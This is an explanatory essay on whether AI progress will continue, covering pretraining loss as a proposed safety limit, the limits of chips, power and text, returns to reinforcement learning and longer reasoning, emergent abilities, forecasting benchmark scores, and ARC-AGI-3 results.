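Figures from Anthropic suggest that the scale of training compute explains only part of recent progress. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, many of them far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The largest training runs of 2025 had probably passed that level. Anthropic's most powerful models may be among the exceptions, but a company can evidently improve a whole product line without using record amounts of compute.

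### Objections to the measure

The series measures how well models predict one company's code, a skill that is clearly relevant to programming, less relevant to scientific research, and barely relevant to everyday conversation. Pachocki says that predicting code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on, and that he chose this test because OpenAI relies on it most. Raschka mentions choosing the share of code in the training data as a routine part of pretraining. If OpenAI increased that share in 2026, loss on code would have fallen faster than loss on prose.

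A result from Microsoft partly addresses another worry, that OpenAI's models did well because their training data had come to resemble OpenAI's private code. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own base model, MAI-2, on the same text. In remarks quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, reported a loss of 0.819 and said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Unless Microsoft also trained on similar private code, a developer can get far below GPT-4's 0.91 without such data. But this result covers only one model, and it doesn't show how OpenAI got from that range to 0.76.

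The tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, also changed during the series. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one version and GPT-4o a newer one, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as before would have the same total penalty spread over fewer tokens. Its loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. This error would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the plateau may look flatter than it was. It could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

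Suleyman says in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that companies' scores are not directly comparable without a correction for their different tokenizers. He said Microsoft could compare its score directly because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer. For other companies he suggested bits per byte, which divides the total penalty by the text's length in bytes. That length is the same however the text is split into tokens.

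Toby Ord has suggested a more damaging possibility, that the shape of the graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase relays his concern with doubt but concedes that he could be right, partly because the test set is small. A gradual change in the training data could make each new model score better than the last, whereas a small test set by itself would normally just scatter the points around the true trend. Jared Kaplan, the physicist behind the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, showed in December 2026 that the losses of his company's models have also fallen over time (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Together with Microsoft's score, this makes it likely that base models really have improved, but the only evidence that they improved seven times faster in 2026 comes from OpenAI's test.

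Even a perfect measurement of pretraining loss would miss the gains from reasoning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with an internal Anthropic version of the capabilities index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, computed from its results on many benchmarks. IT之家 gives these values:

| Model | Loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
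| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Scores for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, likewise rose from 130 to 140, while their losses hardly differed.

The table also helps explain GPT-4.5's poor reception. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o, so the larger pretraining run made it more capable. But OpenAI had announced o1 five months earlier, and o1 scored even higher with no improvement in pretraining loss. Customers and reviewers were comparing GPT-4.5 with models that had gained more from a cheaper method.

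Pachocki answers that loss measures how much ability a model has for post-training to draw out. GPT-4, for example, could already benefit from writing out its steps before OpenAI trained reasoning models to do it well. Kaplan accepts that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a safety limit, because that would have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner than the more capable o3. On the evidence in the table, Kaplan is right that loss cannot rank models trained in different ways, but that evidence doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning would have worked as well on a weaker base model.

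PYMNTS reports a separate objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low loss does not prove that a model is accurate. A model lowers its loss by matching what people wrote, including their mistakes.

### What limits the next increase

To stay on the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute would train a model with about 2.9 trillion parameters on about 58 trillion tokens.

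**Chips.** You put the minimum for this run at 200,000 H100-generation chips. If the 100,000 or more chips that trained GPT-6 Astra are each at least twice as fast as an H100, OpenAI may already have the hardware for such a run, although it has not said how much compute that model used. Keeping up the old pace of a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You calls unrealistic. He thinks a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, but even that would require capacity to grow almost fivefold each year.

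**Memory.** To generate each token, the hardware running a model has to read the model's parameters from fast memory. At one byte per parameter, a model of 2.9 trillion parameters takes up 2.9 terabytes, the full memory of 36 H100 chips. Developers therefore need systems that link many chips closely enough to work as one. The forum writer Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, argues that this requirement will hold back companies such as OpenAI, which lack large-scale access to Google's chips. In 2026 they depend on Nvidia's NVL72 systems, and Nesov expects most of the next important systems, NVL576, to be in place only in 2029. Until then, by this account, OpenAI could train a flagship model as large as its 2026 compute allows but would struggle to offer it to all its users. Google and Anthropic would be able to offer models of that size two or three years earlier.

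**Power.** An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 800,000 needed for 100 times GPT-4's compute would draw about 560 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is more than half the output of a typical nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but the electricity still has to reach one site, or a few sites with very fast connections between them.

**Text.** OpenAI has disclosed only that GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, which doesn't show how close the company is to 58 trillion. Developers can stretch the supply by repeating documents, paying experts to write new ones or generating text with existing models. Generating text has become routine, and SemiAnalysis' account of Claude 3.5 Opus suggests that it can work well. But such text could still improve models less than Chinchilla's formula implies.

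Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in 2025, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its planned capital spending for the year to $85 billion. OpenAI had signed deals that could bring its spending above $1 trillion. These sums are far larger than the cost of any single training run because they also pay for experiments and for serving users. A larger model costs more to serve for as long as people use it.

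The first limit on scaling is probably the supply of large linked systems of chips that a company can spare from serving its users. This was the main constraint in 2025, and Nesov's dates imply that it will last for some companies until about 2029. More spending can relieve the shortage only as fast as manufacturers deliver the systems and utilities connect the sites. Text is likely to become the tighter limit later, because a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much text.

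## Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI's o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o even though the two had almost the same loss, so pretraining can't explain the difference. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base model, so for 18 months its progress came from post-training. During that time, it used compute to train models with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and to let models write more steps or make more attempts at each question.

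### One training step

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup for mathematics problems with known answers. At each step, the model receives 48 problems and writes 16 attempts at each, using up to about 12,000 tokens for reasoning and 2,000 for the solution. A program scores every attempt, then subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts at the same problem.

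Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each right attempt +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts slightly more probable and those in the wrong attempts slightly less. It also caps the influence of any one token, which keeps training stable. The adjusted model then attempts the next 48 problems.

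If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. It learns only from problems it solves some of the time, and these run out as it improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time.

Reinforcement learning uses compute less efficiently than pretraining. In pretraining, every token has a known right answer, but in reinforcement learning a model may generate 14,000 tokens and receive a single score. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

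### One answer

A finished model's weights stay fixed during use, but a developer can still devote more compute to each answer. The developer can allow a longer chain of thought, which gives the model room to check its work and start again, or run many attempts and choose among them.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports results for both approaches on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high school students. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

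Generating more attempts helps a model only if something can pick out the good ones. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points when software chose which programs to submit, and an average of 156 when they were chosen at random. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model could evidently write much better programs than its selection software could identify.

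### What a tenfold increase costs

The same announcement contains two graphs of o1's AIME score, one against training compute and one against compute per answer. Both plot compute on a logarithmic scale and show roughly straight lines, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Ord compared the slopes and found that a hundredfold increase in compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times the compute.

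The table converts those slopes into dollar costs. It starts from $1 million of reinforcement learning, roughly what Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1. The starting price of one cent per answer is invented, and in each column the other kind of spending stays fixed.

| AIME score | Cost of reinforcement learning, paid once | Cost of each answer |
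|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 million | 1 cent |
| 35% | $10 million | 3 cents |
| 50% | $100 million | 10 cents |
| 65% | $1 billion | 32 cents |
| 80% | $10 billion | $1 |

Going from 50% to 80% costs either an extra $9.9 billion in training or an extra 90 cents per answer for longer reasoning. The two costs are equal after 11 billion answers. A chat service that handles a billion questions a day would reach that number in 11 days, while a research group with 10,000 hard questions would pay only $9,000 extra. Long reasoning is therefore much easier to afford in research than in everyday conversation.

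Ord's slopes come from few data points, but a later graph from OpenAI is consistent with them. It shows the score on a version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord also estimates that matching the gain from one full GPT generation would take a millionfold increase. This estimate is much shakier, because it combines the AIME slopes with older estimates of how training compute trades off against compute per answer.

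Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that better training methods can steepen the curve, and that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs. It adds that the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls 5 to 10 times a year overall. At tenfold a year, a $50,000 task would cost $500 after two years.

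The falling price helps users who want what last year's best model could do, but it helps less at the frontier, where each new level of ability starts out expensive. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and may be less capable than their benchmark scores suggest.

### Curves with a ceiling

A percentage score cannot rise in a straight line forever. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

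R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

- R is the share of attempts that succeed after training compute C.
- R₀ is the share that succeeded at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited compute.
- M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B determines how steeply the curve rises.

The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. In the longest, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed it closely. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the result shows that developers can predict the gain from more training on the same kind of problem.

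In one set of runs B was about 2, which means that four times the compute takes a model from 20% to 80% of the possible gain. Further training soon adds almost nothing, and progress then depends on raising the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and a larger model also raised it. The larger model outperformed the smaller one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

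Two 2026 papers support the idea that these curves are predictable but specific to their setting. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that returns depend on compute and on how the base model and the problems fit together, and that the benefit of more attempts per problem levels off. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small game-playing agents and predicted their performance at up to 100 times more compute. Their forecasts worked when they rated agents by how often one outscored another, but failed when they used the average game score. They doubt that such laws exist for every task.

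### What pretraining gives and reasoning adds

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared two Anthropic models to find out how much reinforcement learning helps without longer answers. He took Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and assumed that the previous version of Sonnet was its base. He then estimated how the reasoning model would score if it wrote no more than the earlier one.

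| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of AIME) | 4 points | 45 points |

Longer reasoning accounts for 63% to 92% of the improvement, but only because training taught the model to use chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long. The split helps show who pays for the improvement, since longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. But it is a poor guide to what would happen without reinforcement learning, because the earlier model might have gained little from the extra tokens.

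Models have also become better at reasoning without writing anything down. Epoch AI reports that the reasoning they can do in a single pass through the network, before producing a token, seems to be growing exponentially. Reinforcement learning doesn't appear to be the cause, and the trend may depend on larger models. This suggests that, roughly, pretraining makes each step more powerful and reinforcement learning teaches the model to chain more steps together.

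A better base model also makes reinforcement learning more productive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where experiments take little compute and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The pattern held for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

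These results support Jakub Pachocki's argument that pretraining loss measures how much ability post-training can draw out. They don't contradict Jared Kaplan's objection that loss can't be used to rank models with different post-training, because Shen and colleagues gave all their models the same kind of post-training.

### The one-time-gain argument

Several analysts saw the rapid progress that began in 2024 as a one-time gain. Reinforcement learning started out as a tiny share of training compute. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise total compute by only 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

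Compute for reinforcement learning grew very fast at first. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, probably counting only reinforcement learning, and released o3 four months after o1. In May 2025, Epoch AI expected this growth to reach the limits of the overall budget within about a year, then slow to about fourfold a year, the growth rate of all training compute. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord expected perhaps one or two more cheap jumps beyond GPT-5.

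On the AIME slope, increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months adds 45 points a year, while increasing it fourfold a year adds about 9, a fifth as much. The chess experiments also suggest slower gains. Shen and colleagues calculated that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises slowly with the budget, from about 20% to 28% over the range they examined. A company that raises this share from 1% to 25% gets a one-time 25-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute on top of its normal growth.

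A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, used this argument to forecast a slowdown. The length of software tasks that models could complete had been doubling about every three and a half months, and the post predicted a return to the older pace of every seven months in 2026 or 2027. Commenters noted that the slowdown seemed to have begun after o3 when measured at an 80% success rate, but that this was unclear at 50%. The data could hardly settle whether it had begun. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes its margins of error as very wide, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

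The budget arithmetic still held in 2026, but it no longer predicted overall progress well. Pretraining loss began to fall quickly in February, when the boost from reinforcement learning should have been fading, and OpenAI's later models produced mathematical results that the company considers groundbreaking. The forecast depended on the assumption that nothing would take over from reinforcement learning. If Shen and colleagues' findings apply to large models, the better base models also made each unit of reinforcement learning more productive.

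Reinforcement learning was still producing gains in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows steady improvement for each tenfold increase in training steps, including on tasks outside the training set. Meta doesn't give the compute behind those steps, so its graph can't show whether the gains were starting to require too much compute. Compute may not be the only limit. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5...* notes that expanding post-training also takes many experiments and good data, which a company can't obtain quickly.

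### Beyond checkable tasks

Few conversations have answers that can be marked right or wrong. When OpenAI asked people to compare anonymous responses from GPT-4o and an early version of o1, they strongly preferred o1's for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but did not prefer them for some language tasks. The gains were also uneven within science. On graduate-level questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics and 24 in chemistry but only 8 in biology, perhaps because the biology questions depend more on knowledge than on calculation.

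Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether reinforcement learning on one kind of problem improves performance on others. They trained two openly available models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every task.

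Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses each of its strategies. Training therefore improves performance on new tasks that need the strategies it favoured, and worsens performance on those that need the strategies it suppressed. In a sample of 240 questions, Qwen tried an average of 2.66 different strategies per question after training, down from 3.24. But about 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that the original model had not tried in 16 attempts at the same question, so training also made some rare strategies more common.

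This narrowing affects conversation and research differently. A person chatting with a model usually sees one reply, so the success rate on the first attempt matters most. A mathematician with software that checks proofs can run a thousand attempts and keep the one that works. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues most often found that training raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the original Qwen model almost always failed, training raised the single-attempt rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved at least once from 34% to 51%. Reinforcement learning can therefore help a model solve more hard problems, but it can also remove the unusual approach that a discovery needs.

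Developers can build training tasks for more subjects instead of relying on transfer. Epoch AI says that much of the work since o3 has gone into fields other than mathematics and programming, and Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on training data for health questions. This approach suits parts of research where someone can write a reliable test, such as running an analysis or reproducing a known result. Training models to choose research questions is harder, because a question's value may not be clear for years and quick human ratings may reward questions that only sound promising.

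Long projects may be difficult even when every step can be checked. After reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues' chess models considered more and better moves, but they hardly looked further ahead and still struggled with sequences of more than five moves. But those models were tiny, and much larger models now complete software tasks with far more steps.

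## Whether better prediction brings human-level ability

Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text. To forecast how well the model will converse or do research, a forecaster also has to know how ability changes as loss falls, and whether ability stops improving before it reaches human level.

### Sudden jumps

Early evidence suggested that some abilities appear without warning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance as training compute grows, then climb steeply. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as three-digit addition, until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than chance, while those trained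 with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. If abilities generally arrive like this, nobody can predict them from the results of smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p* and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

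| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number right out of ten | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60% |

The share of perfect answers rises more than fivefold, although the average number of correct tokens rises by less than a fifth. The effect is stronger for longer answers. When an answer is 100 tokens long, a model with 95% accuracy per token gets the whole answer right in 0.6% of attempts, compared with 37% for a model with 99% accuracy.

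Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sudden jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict rule but generated many more test questions, they found that even the small models got some answers right. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They acknowledge that the formula is only an approximation, because errors aren't independent. For example, a mistake in carrying a digit can make the digits that follow wrong.

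Scoring rules don't explain every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on exam questions by the probability they gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. The scores still began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from small models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random starting point. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low for much of a run and then rose sharply. The timing varied between runs, but larger models learned the task earlier and more reliably, and some of the smallest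 never learned it. The jump occurred when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump immediately produced much of the ability.

These were simple skills in tiny models. A broad exam draws on thousands of skills, and if a model acquires them at different times, its total score can rise smoothly even though it learns each one abruptly. That would reconcile the two sides on exam averages, but individual abilities remain hard to predict.

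The all-or-nothing rule is also sometimes right, because one false step invalidates a proof and one wrong character can stop a program from running. A steady fall in loss could therefore bring sudden gains in parts of research.

### Forecasting test scores from compute

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises one tempting wrong answer from 15% to 35%. It now gets the question wrong, despite being better at predicting the right answer.

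Researchers made considerable progress on forecasting in 2026. The usual method fails on hard tests because small models all score near zero, which gives no trend to extend. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got around this by helping the small models. They revealed part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each choice of token, and measured how the score rose with the amount of help. A simplified version of their formula is:

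accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

- C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute.
- H is the amount of help.
- σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.
- The three β values are constants fitted to the small models.

Help and compute enter the same sum, so one unit of help is worth β₂/β₁ powers of ten of compute. To forecast how a large model will do unaided, the researchers put in its compute and set H to zero. (The full formula also allows for a minimum score and for a maximum below 100%.)

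One forecast used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to estimate how a model with 1,000 times as much compute would score on a set of school mathematics problems. It was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

Forecasts can be even closer when little changes except scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicts the loss on the correct answers for each of 17 tasks, converts each loss to an accuracy and combines the accuracies into one score. For a model left out of the fit, the predicted score was 0.384 and the actual score was 0.387. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extended trends from early in a pretraining run to about four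 times the compute, a much smaller jump than OpenAI typically made between generations.

Changing a model's design or training data makes forecasts even less accurate. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks from a model's early results and token-by-token losses. Its average error was 2 points, compared with 3.6 for standard S-shaped curves, even though the curves were given the true future loss. The standard curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families, including one that wasn't a pure transformer, as on familiar ones. A company that changes its network design or data between generations can't assume that the old curve still applies.

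Post-training also changes the relationship, more for some abilities than for others. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that openly available models with 13 billion parameters could reach. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, this figure rose from 3% to 94% on hard competition mathematics, but only from 15% to 52% on a broad test of academic knowledge. On knowledge tests, post-training could add little to base models' scores, and larger models kept a clear lead. This suggests that matching a specialist's breadth of knowledge still depends heavily on scale, while skill at well-defined reasoning depends much more on post-training.

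None of this lets an outsider forecast GPT-7. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found only seven systems with both a training-compute estimate and a METR time horizon. No closed model from 2026 in the sample had a compute estimate. OpenAI can use its own figures, but it still needs a test that resembles the ability in question. Van Adrichem and colleagues' hints require a worked solution, which an open research problem doesn't have.

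### The imitation ceiling

Forecasting a test score means assuming that scores will keep rising toward the maximum. Some forecasters instead expect progress to slow near human level, because pretraining teaches a model to write what people write. A perfect imitation of human text would contain human knowledge, reasoning and errors, so on this view it is a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far beyond human ability.

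This ceiling would hardly matter for everyday conversation, because a layperson's level is at or below it and the training text includes plenty of dialogue. The argument casts more doubt on forecasts about research, especially since published papers mostly record finished work and leave out the wrong turns that a researcher has to learn to recognise.

One reply is that predicting a person can be harder than being that person. A chemist can measure a melting point and write it down, but a model predicting that number has to recall it or work it out without measuring anything. The same model also has to predict what lawyers and medieval historians write, which takes more knowledge than any one of these experts has. Perfect prediction would therefore require ability well beyond that of any individual expert. A real model will not predict perfectly, partly because it can do only limited computation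 before each token and is trained only on text that exists.

Combining many people's knowledge can also produce a more accurate answer to a question than any one of them would give. If five experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right 94% of the time. A model trained on all five experts' answers could outperform each of them in the same way by giving the most common answer. But this works only if their mistakes differ, and it doesn't help with a question that nobody has answered.

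Reinforcement learning weakens the imitation argument more. It rewards an attempt for passing a check, whether or not a person would have written it, so the quality of human text no longer sets the limit. The forecasters who make the argument themselves expect that training on results, and software that coordinates many calls to a model, could take models past human level. A limit remains mostly in work that only people can judge, such as choosing research questions, where a model may not get much better than its raters.

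### Text and the world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raise a different objection, that predicting text doesn't give a model a reliable picture of how the world works. A child learns that unsupported objects fall by watching and touching things, but a language model learns which sentences people write about falling. Marcus often cites chess, where language models that can recite the rules have still made illegal moves.

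LeCun has also argued that small errors must accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. By the same calculation as in the ten-token example, if each token had a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer and no error could be corrected, a 10,000-token chain of thought would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models write chains of that length, and doing so improves their answers because they can find and correct their own mistakes.

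The broader objection is harder to test with written questions, because a model may have read something similar. A better test would put the model in an unfamiliar environment whose rules it can learn only by acting.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designed such a test. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games played on a grid of coloured cells. The games contain no words or numbers, and the player isn't told the rules or even the goal. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones. Most of the games are private, and the designers deliberately made them harder than the public games and different in kind.

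The score measures how efficiently a player learns. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical successful person needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many moves gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A model could total 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more moves than people needed, or by playing some games well and failing others, so the total is not the share of games it solved.

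The human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 is also better than the average layperson's performance. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans because at least two members of the public completed each one, usually out of about ten who tried. In the data released with its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. The baseline number of moves for each level comes only from people who completed that level, so matching it means learning as efficiently as a layperson who succeeds.

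When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing memory, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Those two runs used different reasoning settings, but at the setting used for the 62.7% run, the model still scored 98.6% with OpenAI's tools.

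The 62.7% measures learning and note-taking together, because in the standard setup the model keeps only what it wrote in its visible notes. The fair comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the same setup. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of 7.8% with 99.9%, which mixes the two setups. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already claimed in the summer that Sol did much better when it kept its reasoning, enough to beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Within the standard setup, the improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% still took only about two months.

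The 99.9% result is the better measure of learning alone. In the 98.6% run, the model needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that the model can learn a small, unfamiliar system at least as efficiently as a successful layperson. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

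How the model played also bears on LeCun's and Marcus's objection. In its notes, it tracked where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it still had to make, using a compact shorthand it had made up. In a separate experiment that let it write code, it built a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on screen. The result was a fairly literal model of the game's world, which the language model could not have copied from a description of the game.

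OpenAI might have trained GPT-6 Astra on similar games. The foundation suspects in its paper that something similar happened with its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for their puzzles without being told it. Differences between the public and private games make such training less useful, but outsiders can't rule it out. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, so the test is saturated and models from more than one company have the ability.

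Success on one puzzle test doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on its successor. ARC Prize says that GPT-6 Astra's result on the newer test is not proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A laboratory scientist works with noisy instruments and can't simply restart a failed experiment. Astra's result disproves the claim that language models cannot learn how an unfamiliar world works, but it doesn't show how well they cope with real-world conditions like these.

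### Learning on the job

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the model lacked an ability important for general intelligence, which was to keep learning after deployment. An employee can remember a correction a year later, but a model starts each task with the same weights, however often people have corrected it.

Developers work around this by giving the model text to read. It can read the current conversation, search old ones and keep notes in files, and it can learn a good deal from this text without any change to its weights. GPT-6 Astra learned each game in ARC-AGI-3 from nothing, but this kind of learning can be fragile. The model's score dropped by 36 points when it had to rely on its own notes instead of its full reasoning.

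The games are also short, and people who finished one took a median of 8.1 minutes. A research project can last for years, and much of what a researcher learns, such as which instrument drifts in warm weather or which colleague's data needs checking, never goes into a paper. Notes can hold many such facts, but it is less clear that they can replace the gradual improvement in judgement that comes with practice, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure that.

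In conversation, the limitation matters most when someone talks with a model over a long period. Someone chatting for ten minutes may never notice it, but people expect a friend to remember last year's conversations and to have been changed by them. Stored notes can more easily preserve what was said than change the model as those conversations would have changed a friend.

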